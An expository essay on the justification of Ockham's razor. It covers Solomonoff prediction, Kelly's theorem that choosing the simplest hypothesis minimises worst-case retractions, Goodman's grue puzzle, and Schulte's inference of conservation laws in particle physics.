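Neither hypothesis has a free parameter to average over, so Kelly's point about dividing the prior among many values does not apply. The result also does not require assuming that one boat is more probable in advance than two, but it does depend on facts about boats. If the second boat always came from the same club as the first, and each club painted all its boats one colour, the probability of two red boats would be 0.3 on either hypothesis, and the sightings would favour neither hypothesis. Crick's argument for a single origin of life depends on biological facts in the same way.

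The coin example needs more than likelihoods, because "the chance of heads is not 0.5" gives no definite probability to 55 heads until someone assigns weights to the other possible chances. Sober describes the same difficulty for general relativity. The theory gives a definite probability to the bending of starlight that Arthur Eddington observed during a solar eclipse, but the claim that the theory is false does not, because it covers every alternative, including theories nobody has thought of. Some philosophers therefore use likelihoods only to compare specific hypotheses.

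A hypothesis can also have a higher likelihood than its rival and still be improbable. If someone draws an ace from a pack of cards, the draw favours "every card is an ace" over "the pack is normal" by 13 to 1. Hardly anyone would conclude that the pack is all aces, because such packs are rare.

### Counting the length of a program

Another approach is to keep a prior that favours simplicity but look for an objective reason to adopt it. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior for sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode any data.

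1. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Feed it random bits, with 0 and 1 equally probable each time.
3. The probability that the input begins with a particular program of n bits is 1/2ⁿ.
4. The prior probability of a sequence is the total probability of all the inputs that make the computer print it, counting each only up to the point where the sequence is complete.

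A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to this total, and a 20-bit program contributes less than a millionth. A sequence of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a short program, so its prior is fairly high. Most sequences of a million coin tosses have no program much shorter than the sequence. To predict the next bit, one compares the priors of the two possible continuations.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities of the process that generates the data, provided that a computer can at least approximate those probabilities. The total expected error over an endless sequence of predictions is at most −log₂ w, where w is the prior weight of the true process. Error here means the extra loss, on a standard logarithmic scale, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. If w is 1/1,024, the total is at most 10.

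The method thus favours simple patterns but also learns complex ones. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2010) writes that the more one can compress data, the better one can predict, and claims to have a justification of Ockham's razor.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the convergence result gives no such justification. Solomonoff's method has many versions because there are many universal computers. A theorem from 2013 shows that these versions are exactly the Bayesian methods that give some weight to every process of the kind just described, provided that a computer can also approximate the weights. The limit of −log₂ w holds for Bayesian methods whatever weights they use. The method converges because the true process has some weight, whether or not simpler processes have more.

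For example, suppose a simple process has weight 1/8 and a complex one has weight 1/1,024. The limit on total error is 3 if the simple process is the true one and 10 if the complex one is. If we exchange the weights, the limits become 10 and 3. Favouring the simple process gives a lower limit if that process is true and a higher one if it isn't, so the theorem gives someone who does not know which process is true no reason to prefer either set of weights.

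The measure of simplicity also depends on the computer. We can modify an ordinary universal computer to print the values of the cubic 5 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) when the first input bit is 1, and to run the rest of the input as usual when it is 0. The modified computer is still universal, and each ordinary program becomes only one bit longer, but the cubic now has a one-bit program, which makes it simpler than the constant law y = 5. Program lengths on any two universal computers provably differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the pair and can be arbitrarily large. Solomonoff hoped for years to find an objectively best computer, and eventually accepted the choice as a subjective part of the prior.

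Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of a half or less. A computer can produce this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. People can use computable approximations to Solomonoff's method, but different approximations do not always converge to the same predictions, as Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

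In 2016 Sterkenburg still saw promise in a more modest claim, close to Reichenbach's, that Solomonoff's method predicts as well in the long run as any method people could design. He is more pessimistic in his 2026 paper, where he argues that an extension of Putnam's argument excludes Solomonoff's method from the methods people could use, and that any usable approximation loses the long-run guarantee. He concludes that every usable method must have restrictive assumptions, and that investigators would do better to examine these than to look for a universal prior.

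### What convergence adds

Solomonoff's result is a special case of Bayesian consistency. If an investigator has a list of hypotheses that each assign probabilities to the data, and the true one has a prior above zero, the investigator's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. A prior favouring simple hypotheses therefore does not permanently prevent the investigator from learning a complex truth, and the investigator need not be sure that the world is simple.

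However, the theorem applies equally to priors that favour complex hypotheses, and it puts no limit on how long people with different priors can take to agree. Sober illustrates Bayes's theorem with a tuberculosis test that comes out positive for 96% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. Suppose one doctor starts with a probability of 0.1% that a patient is infected and another starts with 50%. After one positive result, the first doctor's probability is 4.6% and the second's is 98%. After three independent positive results, both are above 99%. The starting probability hardly matters by then, but it makes a large difference if a doctor has to decide after one test.

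Disagreement can last much longer when the simple hypothesis is nearly true. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.51, and the observed frequency stays very close to that. With the same priors as before, the data at first favour the false hypothesis that the coin is fair. They favour it by about 24 to 1 after 2,500 tosses and 1,275 heads, and continue to favour it until about 24,000 tosses. An investigator who began with the prior spread evenly over all the chances would also converge to 0.51, but would never have thought the coin exactly fair.

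## How does choosing the simplest hypothesis limit changes of mind?

Many methods converge to the truth. Kelly proposes to choose among them much as programmers choose among programs that solve the same problem, by comparing their efficiency. Programmers compare how much time or memory each program uses. Kelly mainly compares how many retractions each method requires, where a retraction is a change of mind that gives up an answer the investigator had adopted. He proves that, in the worst case, an investigator who follows Ockham's razor and never drops the simplest answer without cause has to change their mind once for each complication in the true law. Jumping ahead to a complicated answer can lead to at least one more change of mind than that.

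Kelly compares the simplest hypothesis to a highway entrance. In his story, a driver lost in a small town asks a resident the way home, and she sends him to the highway entrance. She gives every stranger the same directions, though she has no idea where any of them live. A driver who ignores her ends up on a mountain road and has to turn round and pass her again before he can start for home. Her advice is good even if the entrance lies in the opposite direction from his house. The comparison holds only if scientists have to go through simpler answers to reach a complicated truth, and the main step of Kelly's proof is to show that, in the worst case, they do.

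### Counting retractions

The idea of counting changes of mind comes from mathematical logic. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a computer could decide if it were allowed to change its answer finitely many times. The machine prints "yes" or "no" and may later print the opposite. Its last answer must be correct, but an observer cannot tell whether the latest answer is the last.

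No computer can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop running if it must give a single final answer. But a computer can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if the program stops, so its last answer is always correct after at most one change. Putnam remarked that it is obviously better to know a fixed limit on how many changes a machine will need, and he worked out which questions have such a limit.

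The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the field to Putnam and to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied how a learner could settle on the right grammar for a language. According to Kelly, later researchers counted changes of mind mainly to classify problems by difficulty. He and the philosopher Oliver Schulte began using the count to choose among methods because they wanted to answer Salmon's complaint that convergence doesn't constrain the short run. Schulte's *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001) lists three aims of inquiry: to converge to a correct theory, to do so fast, and to do so with few retractions.

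Schulte applied these aims to Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, which Fitzpatrick (2013) summarizes in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are "grue", meaning that those first examined after some unknown date are blue. One investigator says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then names the date of the change, and so retracts at most once. Another investigator first predicts that the change will come in 2050. If emeralds are still green after that, they have to switch to "all green", and a blue emerald in 2060 would then force a second retraction.

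Both investigators converge, so the choice between them rests on the number of retractions. The argument does not treat "grue" as a defective word, which is an advantage over Salmon's attempt to exclude it. However, its result depends on the list of possibilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same reasoning favours a grue hypothesis on some other lists.

### Effects that may appear late

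Kelly's theorem extends this reasoning to questions with any number of possible complications, which he calls empirical effects. An effect is an observable departure from a simpler hypothesis. If the departure isn't real, it never shows up in the data, but if it is real, it may take arbitrarily long to show up. In the polynomial example, the first effect appears when the readings rule out every constant, the second when they rule out every straight line, and so on. A quadratic law therefore has two effects.

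In general terms, the problem is as follows.

- There is a list of possible effects, which may be endless, but only finitely many of them will ever appear.
- At each stage the laboratory reports which effects have appeared so far, and these reports are never mistaken.
- The investigator either names the effects that will ever appear or gives no answer.
- The correct answer is the set of effects that do eventually appear.

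The simplest answer compatible with the reports is that no new effects will appear. Always giving this answer is one way to converge, as it was for polynomials. Kelly thinks several real problems have roughly this structure, including finding out which variables a quantity depends on and which particle reactions are possible.

The limit to finitely many effects is essential. If there could also be infinitely many, an adversary could wait each time until the investigator said "that is all" and then produce a new effect. The true answer would be "infinitely many", but the investigator would keep returning to finite answers. An investigator who avoided this by refusing at some point to say "that is all" would be wrong if no more effects appeared. Kelly credits this result to Gold.

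In this theory, a world is a complete history of everything the laboratory will ever report. Kelly counts three things against the investigator in each world: the number of false answers, the number of retractions, and how late each retraction occurs. Withdrawing an answer counts as a retraction even if the investigator doesn't replace it. Moving from no answer to an answer does not, because the investigator gives nothing up.

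Suppose the true law is a slightly tilted line whose slope first becomes detectable at reading 401. Someone following Ockham's razor answers "constant" for the first 400 readings and then switches to "linear", giving 400 false answers and making one retraction. A rival answers "linear" for 100 readings, "constant" for the next 300, and "linear" again once the slope is detectable. The rival gives only 300 false answers but retracts twice, at readings 101 and 401.

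Kelly considers one record better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on some. He does not weigh false answers against retractions, so neither investigator has the better record in this world. To compare times, he matches each retraction in one record with a different retraction in the other that comes no earlier. The retraction at reading 401 in the first record matches the one at 401 in the second, and the rival's retraction at 101 is an extra. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, explain that comparing the first retraction in one record with the first in the other would wrongly give the rival credit for an unnecessary early retraction.

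### The theorem

The worst-case cost of a method is the highest cost it can incur over a given set of worlds. Kelly sorts worlds into classes by how many more effects will appear after the reports so far. Class 0 contains the worlds with no further effects, class 1 those with exactly one more, and so on. He compares methods one class at a time because, if all worlds were taken together, any method that converges to the truth might face a law with a thousand effects and have to retract a thousand times. Computer scientists similarly compare two programs' running times on inputs of the same length, since no program has a time limit that covers inputs of every length.

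The theorem needs three more definitions.

- An investigator is stalwart if, having adopted the simplest answer, they keep it for as long as it remains the simplest.
- A convergent method is efficient at a given moment if its worst-case cost in every class is at least as good as that of every convergent method that has given the same answers so far.
- A method is strongly beaten at a given moment if some convergent method that has given the same answers so far has a better worst-case cost in every class that contains any worlds.

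Kelly proves that, for any convergent method and any moment in an inquiry, the following three statements are either all true or all false.

1. From now on, the investigator is stalwart and gives either the simplest answer or none.
2. From now on, the method is always efficient.
3. From now on, the method is never strongly beaten.

The step from the first statement to the second is the defence of the razor, and the step from the third to the first is the case against every other method. Someone who says "linear" while a constant still fits the data, or drops "constant" before the data rule it out, has a better option at that moment in every class of worlds. No method does slightly worse than the razor in some classes and equally well in the rest.

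The statement does not assign simple laws a higher probability, or any probability at all. Kelly takes the general principle from computer science, where using a procedure is justified if no other procedure could do better.

### The proof, using polynomials

The proof uses an imaginary adversary, which Kelly calls "nature", to choose the law and the readings. The adversary need not decide on the law in advance, but it must eventually keep to one polynomial law, and every interval must contain the true value.

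1. The adversary starts with readings that fit y = 5. Any convergent investigator must eventually say "constant". If the investigator never did, the adversary could go on like this forever, the true law would be constant, and the investigator would fail to converge.
2. Suppose the investigator says "constant" after 1,000 readings between x = 0 and x = 10, each of which places y within 0.001 of 5. The line y = 5 + 0.00005x is never more than 0.0005 from 5 over that range, so it fits all 1,000 readings. The adversary now takes readings from this line.
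3. Once the intervals are ten times narrower, they place y below 5.0001 at x = 0 and above 5.0004 at x = 10, so no constant fits. The investigator has to give up "constant" and must eventually say "linear", for the same reason as before.
4. The law y = 5 + 0.00005x + 0.000001x(10 − x) is never more than 0.000025 from the line over the same range, so it fits all the readings too. The adversary switches to this law, and the investigator must eventually give up "linear" and say "quadratic".

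Because the adversary can stop at any step or continue to any degree, every convergent investigator may have to retract at least n times in a world with n effects. A stalwart investigator who follows the razor retracts at most n times, since each retraction requires a new effect. No convergent method, then, has a better worst case than the razor.

Suppose a rival says "linear" before any slope appears in the readings. The adversary again starts with readings that fit a constant. The rival must eventually switch to "constant", and the adversary can then continue as before.

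| True law | Following the razor | Starting with "linear" |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant (0 retractions) | linear, constant (1) |
| linear | constant, linear (1) | linear, constant, linear (2) |
| quadratic | constant, linear, quadratic (2) | linear, constant, linear, quadratic (3) |

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson raise what they call an awkward question: how can anyone do worse at finding the truth by choosing a complex theory that happens to be true? The middle row shows how. The rival starts with the right answer, has to drop it while the readings keep fitting a constant, and must return to it later. An investigator who follows the razor never drops an answer and then returns to it.

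The proof also applies to an investigator who insists on degree seven for the first thousand readings. Suppose the law does have degree seven, but its first effect takes more than a thousand readings to show and the others follow slowly. This investigator may have to drop "degree seven" for "constant" and then climb through every degree back to seven, which makes eight retractions. Someone who follows the razor retracts at most seven times. If the law is constant, the investigator who started with degree seven retracts once, and the one who follows the razor never retracts.

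Being stalwart matters for a similar reason. Suppose an investigator says "constant", then grows uneasy and withdraws it, although no effect has appeared. That is already one retraction. If no slope appears, the investigator must eventually say "constant" again, and the adversary can then force the usual retractions in addition to the first. An investigator who had kept the answer would have one fewer retraction in every class.

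False answers contribute much less to the result than retractions do. In class 0, someone who follows the razor gives no false answers from then on, whereas a rival who posits an unseen effect gives at least one. In every other class, the worst-case number of false answers is unlimited for every method, because the adversary can let an investigator repeat "constant" a million times before the slope shows. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that retractions are better at showing the difference between methods.

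Kelly accepts that science advances by giving up mistaken theories. By the theorem's standard, a scientist is at fault only for retractions that a different choice would have avoided, not for those that new effects force on everyone.

### Going back after a lapse

In another of Kelly's examples, a machine emits particles at irregular intervals, and the investigator has to say how many there will be in all. After two particles, an investigator who has already retracted two published reports says "three" to avoid another retraction. When no third particle comes for a long time, the investigator goes back to "two", and then the third particle appears. Saying "two" after the second particle would have led to one fewer retraction.

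Kelly also considers an investigator who misses part of the inquiry. Suppose someone says "two", falls asleep, and wakes to learn that four particles have now appeared. Someone who stayed awake may have gone from "two" to "three" to "four", with two retractions. The sleeper could go directly from "two" to "four", with one. If the sleeper instead says "five" and later changes to "four", both have retracted twice. But the sleeper still wasted a retraction, because saying "four" on waking would have required only one. Kelly therefore compares methods only from the present onward, and only if they have given the same answers so far.

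The times of retractions matter when an investigator has already departed from Ockham's razor. Suppose the investigator chose "linear" yesterday, although a constant fitted the data and still does. Switching to "constant" today takes one retraction, and so does waiting until the data make "linear" untenable. If only the number of retractions counted, there would be no reason to switch today. Counting their times favors switching today because the retraction then comes sooner.

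Economists usually give less weight to later losses, which would favour delaying a change of mind. Kelly replies that there is no point in living with a mistake longer than necessary, or in basing further conclusions on it that will have to be dropped along with it. This seems right for a scientist whose colleagues are building on the result. Preferring earlier changes of mind also makes the theorem more useful in practice. Scientists often fail to think of the simplest theory in time, or reject it because of an objection that turns out to be mistaken, and the theorem still gives them a reason to return to it.

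### What the theorem does not promise

Kelly acknowledges that the result does not show the razor does best in every world. If an investigator says "linear" on a hunch and the slope shows at the next reading, that investigator retracts nothing, while someone who had said "constant" must retract once. The razor also has no better worst case over all worlds together, since every method's worst case is then infinite. Its advantage appears only when one compares worst cases class by class. Kelly (2004) emphasises that the theorem does not indicate what the truth is now, because any number of retractions may still lie ahead.

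The remaining limit concerns the expected number of retractions, which is the average weighted by the probabilities of the possible worlds. An investigator who can assign those probabilities may care more about this average than about the worst case. Kelly gives a general formula for the simple question of whether an effect will ever appear.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that y is constant, a 0.6 probability that it varies and the variation shows within 100 readings, and a 0.1 probability that it varies but the variation shows only later. One investigator follows the razor from the start, saying "constant" until variation shows. A rival says "not constant" for 100 readings, changes to "constant" if no variation has shown by then, and changes back if it shows later. The last column of the table adds a third investigator, who gives no answer for 100 readings and then follows the razor.

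| World | Probability | Razor from the start | "Not constant" first | No answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no effect | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| early effect | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| late effect | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected retractions | | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Someone who follows the razor from the start can expect 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 changes of mind. The rival can expect 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the rival does better on average. If waiting for 10,000 readings reduced the probability of a late effect to 0.01, the rival's expected number would fall to 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.32, while the razor follower's would stay at 0.7.

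The razor does better than this rival only if the probability of an early effect is below one half. For the razor to do at least as well as every such rival, however long the rival waits, the constant hypothesis must have a probability of at least one half. Assuming that would beg the question, since the argument was supposed to work without a bias toward simple hypotheses. Kelly concludes that Bayesians must either beg the question or firmly oppose the razor.

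That conclusion holds only if the investigator must answer from the first reading. Kelly's version of the razor allows "no answer", and the third investigator in the table uses this option. That investigator's expected number of retractions is the probability of a late effect, 0.1. The rival's is twice that probability plus the probability of no effect, so it is at least as high whatever the probabilities are. On this question, then, an investigator who is free to wait never has to break the razor to keep the average number of retractions low.

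But waiting has a drawback that Kelly does not count. An investigator could bring the expected number of retractions arbitrarily close to zero by staying silent for longer and longer, but would be of no use to anyone in the meantime. Nor does the theorem give a reason to answer sooner, since under it the investigator who speaks at once and the one who waits are equally efficient. If a decision is due by the tenth reading, the investigator must answer by then, and the choice between the two who give an answer depends on how probable an early effect is.

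### Does the argument need a hostile nature?

The adversary in the proof waits until the investigator commits to an answer and then produces evidence against it. Critics may object that nature does not behave like this, and that a method that does well against such an adversary may be needlessly cautious when there isn't one.

The proof uses the adversary only to find a world that causes trouble, and doesn't need the adversary after that, so it doesn't assume that the world is malicious. A line with a slope of 0.00005 yields the same readings whether or not anyone intends to embarrass the investigator. A rival who says "linear" for 100 readings will have to retract twice, through bad luck at most, whenever the slope is too small to show in those readings but large enough to show after the rival has given up on "linear".

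If the true law is constant (class 0), anyone who posits a slope and converges to the truth must retract at least once, whatever order the readings come in, while someone who follows the razor never has to. The razor therefore has the advantage in every world in class 0. The extra retraction depends on when the effects appear only in the other classes.

The harder part of the objection is why the worst case should matter so much there. Fitzpatrick reports Kelly's answer that we do not know at the outset which world we are in. Averaging over the worlds would require probabilities, and choosing them would bring back the bias the argument was meant to avoid. Kelly says a worst-case argument "respects each world and each theory equally".

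Comparing worst cases favours no theory in advance, but it does not give equal weight to every world, because only the worst world in a class affects the comparison. In the table of expected retractions, the early and late effects both belong to class 1. The rival has the worse record in that class because of the late effect, which has a probability of 0.1, while the early effect, which has a probability of 0.6, makes no difference. If we put the worlds with an early effect in a separate class, the rival would retract less often there than someone who said "constant" from the start.

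Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that sorting worlds by the number of effects is not arbitrary, because one expects retractions to increase with that number, much as one expects a program to take longer on a longer input. This is a reasonable argument for sorting worlds this way, but it doesn't prove that no other way is sensible. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* makes the related complaint that the theorems rely on less than compelling definitions of "complexity" and "faster", though it treats this as a problem that further work could solve.

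The comparison with computing also gives the critics some support. Quicksort, a popular sorting procedure, can take time proportional to the square of the list's length. Other procedures never take that long, but programmers have used quicksort for decades because the lists that slow it down are rare. They know enough about their lists to accept a poor worst case when quicksort is fast on average.

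How much the theorem should influence an investigator therefore depends on what they know about when effects tend to appear. A chemist measuring how much of a new salt dissolves at different temperatures knows that for most salts the amount changes noticeably. If she has to answer before taking a reading, it is sensible to say that the amount varies, and the risk of an extra retraction is worth taking. A physicist asking whether a supposed constant of nature is slowly drifting has no similar record of past cases. Any drift could be of any size, including one too small to detect with the next century's instruments. If the physicist announces a drift before any reading shows it, the announcement will have to be withdrawn if there is no drift, and may have to be withdrawn and then made again if the drift is very slight.

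## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another?

The efficiency theorem limits how often an investigator has to change their mind, but it relies on a list of effects chosen in advance. On the usual list, the constant law is simpler than the linear one because a slope counts as an effect and its absence does not. An investigator who described the same readings in other terms might choose a different list. Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows how easily this can happen.

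### Rewriting a hypothesis in other words

With Goodman's date set at 2050, grue emeralds are green if first examined before then and blue if first examined later. Warren (2021) describes a natural first objection, that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered with a matching word, "bleen", for emeralds that are blue if first examined before 2050 and green if first examined later. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green".

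| Hypothesis | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green throughout | grue before 2050, bleen from then on |
| All emeralds are grue | green before 2050, blue from then on | grue throughout |

Each hypothesis looks uniform in one language and irregular in the other, so counting words cannot show which is simpler.

An equation's simplicity also depends on the variables used to write it. If we define z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the cubic y = 5 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) becomes z = 5, and the constant law y = 5 becomes the cubic z = 5 − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

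Counting free parameters is no more reliable. The family y = a + bx has two, but a single number can store both if we alternate their digits. For example, 50.1324 stores a = 5.12 in its odd-numbered digits and b = 0.34 in its even-numbered ones. Leaving negative numbers aside, this encoding describes the same lines with one parameter. The encoding is clumsy, but that is already a judgment about simplicity, and it doesn't come from counting parameters.

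### Counting retractions in either language

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, compares hypotheses by how many times an investigator who starts with them may have to retract, rather than by how they are worded. His list, described in the last section, contains "all green" and a grue hypothesis for every possible date. An investigator who starts with "all green" retracts at most once, while one who starts with "grue from 2050" may have to retract twice.

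Suppose both of them now describe emeralds as grue or bleen. One says "grue before 2050, bleen from then on" and gives this up only if a blue emerald turns up, whatever they call its colour. The other says "all grue", drops it when the first emerald of 2050 is bleen, and may have to drop the replacement when a grue one appears in 2060. The first may still have to give up a hypothesis once, and the second twice.

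They stay the same because they depend on what we can learn from observing emeralds, which translation doesn't change. No number of green emeralds proves that all are green. But if the first blue emerald appears in 2060, only one hypothesis on Schulte's list fits the observations. An investigator can therefore switch from "all green" to the hypothesis with the right date and never have to switch again.

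Schulte adds a requirement of speed, which Kelly's theorem lacks. A method fails this requirement if another convergent method reaches the truth at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. This rules out staying silent for a while. Schulte and Kelly proved that saying "all green" until a blue emerald appears is the only convergent method that meets this requirement and also has the lowest worst-case number of retractions.

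### What nature can force

Kelly turns this kind of comparison into a general definition. A sequence of answers is forcible if, for every convergent method, there is a world in which the method gives those answers in that order, perhaps with others in between. "Constant, linear, quadratic" is forcible, as the adversary in the efficiency proof showed, but "linear, constant" is not, because someone who follows the razor never gives those answers in that order. Likewise, "all green, then grue from 2060" is forcible, but the reverse order is not.

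Roughly, the complexity of an answer is the number of steps, or changes of answer, in the longest forcible sequence that leads to it. The constant hypothesis has complexity 0, the linear 1 and the quadratic 2. Kelly's exact version depends on which sequences are still forcible given the data. Before the data show a slope, these include "constant, linear, quadratic". Once they show one, only sequences that begin with "linear" or something higher remain. The complexity of a world, given the data so far, is the largest number of changes that could still occur before the inquiry ends.

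This definition depends only on which worlds are possible and which of them share an answer, so the choice of words, symbols or parameters doesn't affect it. The complexities would be the same even if the laboratory reported its results in a grue-like code mixed with a lot of irrelevant information. Nobody has to list the effects beforehand either. Kelly holds that for polynomial laws, causal structures and conservation laws, the definition yields the effects that people would have named anyway.

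### What data can never rule out

Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, define hypothesis P as simpler than hypothesis Q if, whenever P is true, Q is false but no data will ever refute it. This definition does not refer to methods. They state it in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring distance. Here a world is close to a hypothesis if no finite body of data from that world would rule the hypothesis out.

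Suppose the true law is y = 5. The linear hypothesis is then false, since it requires a nonzero slope, but no finite set of readings will refute it, because a slight enough slope always fits. If the true law is instead a tilted line, narrow enough intervals will eventually exclude every constant. The constant hypothesis is therefore simpler than the linear one.

The definition avoids two problems with Popper's account. On his account, adding "all swans are white" to Newton's law of gravitation makes a simpler theory. Genin and Kelly, who trace this kind of objection to the philosopher Clark Glymour, require the simpler hypothesis to be incompatible with the other. The combination is compatible with Newton's law, so it does not count as simpler. The other problem is the single curve y = 5 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which one reading can refute. If that curve is the true law, a reading at x =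 10 will help to refute "constant", so the definition does not count the curve as simpler than the constant hypothesis.

However, the definition does not rule out guessing that emeralds will turn blue on a particular date, so Schulte's count of retractions is still needed for that. By the definition, "always green" is simpler than "blue from some date on", because no sample of green emeralds refutes the latter, but it is not simpler than "blue from 2050 on", because green emeralds in 2050 would refute that.

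Genin and Kelly use a theorem about cycles to connect their definition of simplicity to inquiry. An investigator goes through a cycle by giving up an answer for one that contradicts it and later returning to the first. For suitably posed questions, any convergent method that never leads to a cycle obeys Ockham's razor.

Someone who says "linear" while a constant still fits risks a cycle, because they may have to switch to "constant" and later return to "linear", as in the efficiency proof. This argument avoids the dispute about whether to compare worst cases by sorting worlds into classes by their number of effects, since it doesn't use those classes. But it does assume that returning to an abandoned answer is a fault worth avoiding.

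### Conservation laws in particle physics

Schulte has applied this approach to a problem in particle physics. Physicists explain why some reactions between particles never occur by giving each kind of particle a fixed amount of certain quantities and requiring the total of each quantity to be the same before and after a reaction.

| Particle | Electric charge | Baryon number | Electron number |
|---|---|---|---|
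| neutron | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| proton | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| electron | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| electron antineutrino | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| positron | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| neutral pion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neutron can decay into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino because charge, baryon number and electron number all balance. A proton cannot decay into a neutral pion and a positron because, although charge would balance, the baryon number would fall from 1 to 0 and the electron number from 0 to −1.

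The problem is to infer which other reactions can occur from those observed. A possible reaction is much like one of Kelly's effects, since it may take arbitrarily long to appear. The efficient method is to adopt the laws that forbid as many unobserved reactions as possible.

These laws cannot forbid every unobserved reaction. Suppose two protons collide and produce two protons and a neutral pion. The protons on each side cancel out, so the pion must carry zero of every conserved quantity. Any conservation laws that allow this reaction therefore also allow the collision to produce two protons and any number of neutral pions.

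Schulte (2008), in *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, gives a limit on how often the method can require a change.

1. Suppose there are n known particles. Write each reaction as a list of n numbers, one per particle, giving the amount used up minus the amount produced.
2. If conservation laws allow several reactions, they also allow any reaction whose list one can get by multiplying the others by constants and adding them.
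3. A new reaction therefore forces a change only if one cannot get its list from the earlier ones in this way.
4. By a basic theorem of linear algebra, at most n lists of n numbers can be independent in this sense. The investigator changes the predictions at most n times.

He proves that no other convergent method stays within this limit. The proof assumes that some set of conservation laws makes the right predictions and that every possible reaction eventually occurs. Physicists do make the second assumption, that anything not forbidden is compulsory, and jokingly call it the totalitarian principle.

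Schulte then ran the method on 205 observed reactions, 199 of them decays from the standard reference work on particles. The resulting laws allow exactly the same reactions as the five conservation laws that physicists had adopted, for electric charge, baryon number, electron number, muon number and tau number.

The method recovers only the predictions of these laws, not the laws themselves. Replacing baryon number with the sum of baryon number and muon number, while keeping the other four laws, would allow and forbid the same reactions. There are infinitely many such alternatives, and no observation can distinguish them. Schulte therefore adds a preference for laws that sort particles into families with no overlap. He shows that, given charge, the only such sorting is into baryons and the electron, muon and tau families. *Algorithmic Derivation of Additive Selection Rules and Particle Families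 from Reaction Data* (Schulte and Drew, 2006) describes a program that rediscovered these family laws from frequent decays. But this is a further preference for simplicity, and counting retractions doesn't support it, because the alternatives all make the same predictions.

The accepted laws also turned out not to be exact. Experiments around 1998 to 2000 showed that neutrinos have mass, which lets a muon neutrino turn into a tau neutrino, breaking the conservation of muon number. Schulte confines his study to the physics before that discovery. Someone using the efficient method would have made the same mistake as the physicists and corrected it on the same evidence. The agreement shows only that the physicists' conclusions fit the method, not that they used it. They had evidence besides lists of reactions, such as the large gap in mass between the lightest baryon and the heaviest of the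 other particles then known.

One result conflicts with the popular version of the razor, which says not to multiply entities. In Schulte (2001), *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics*, an imaginary particle K turns into a particle μ, and two Ks can also collide to produce two Ks and two μs. If no other particles are involved, μ must carry zero of every conserved quantity, because the collision adds two μs and changes nothing else. K must also carry zero, because it turns into μ. Conservation laws then could not forbid any reaction between them.

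Now suppose the collision also produced a particle nobody detected. If K and μ each carry 1 unit of some quantity and the hidden particle carries −2, both reactions balance. Two Ks still cannot turn into a single μ, because hidden particles change the total by even numbers and the totals differ by 1. The laws that forbid the most unobserved reactions therefore require an extra, unseen particle, so the simplest hypothesis in Kelly's sense sometimes contains more things. The guarantee is weaker in such cases, because without a known limit on the number of hidden particles, there is no limit on the number of changes.

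### Different questions, different answers

The definitions do not depend on language, but they do depend on which possibilities the investigator considers. Suppose the only hypotheses are "all green" and "grue from 2050". The first emerald of 2050 will show which is true. An investigator who guesses either one before then will retract at most once, and one who waits will never retract, so counting retractions no longer gives a reason to prefer green. Schulte's argument works only if the colour might change at any date and there is no latest possible date for the change.

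The philosopher David Chart went further and constructed a list on which the efficient answer is "all grue". His list included stones that are green at first, then blue for a while, then green for ever. In a simple list of this kind, emeralds are green before 2050 and then blue, either for ever or for a limited period before they turn green again. "All green" is the case in which the blue period has no length. Someone who says "all grue" retracts at most once, when the first green emerald from 2050 or later shows when the blue period ended. Someone who says "all green" may have to switch to "all grue" in 2050 and then switch again when green emeralds reappear.

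In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts that Chart's construction is correct and takes it as proof that the theory has no bias toward the words "green" and "blue". He argues that deciding which hypotheses deserve attention is a separate problem, which his theory does not address. This reply is fair, but it makes an important concession, because that decision depends on what we already believe about emeralds. We dismiss Chart's list because we know of nothing that would turn emeralds blue in 2050.

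Which answer is simplest also depends on the question, even when the possible worlds stay the same. Genin and Kelly consider someone who asks only whether the degree of a polynomial law is even or odd. Whatever even degree the law has, a higher odd degree remains possible, so "even" is simpler than "odd". By the same reasoning, "odd" is simpler than "even", so neither is simplest. If the person asks for the exact degree instead, the simplest answer is "constant", which has degree zero and is therefore even.

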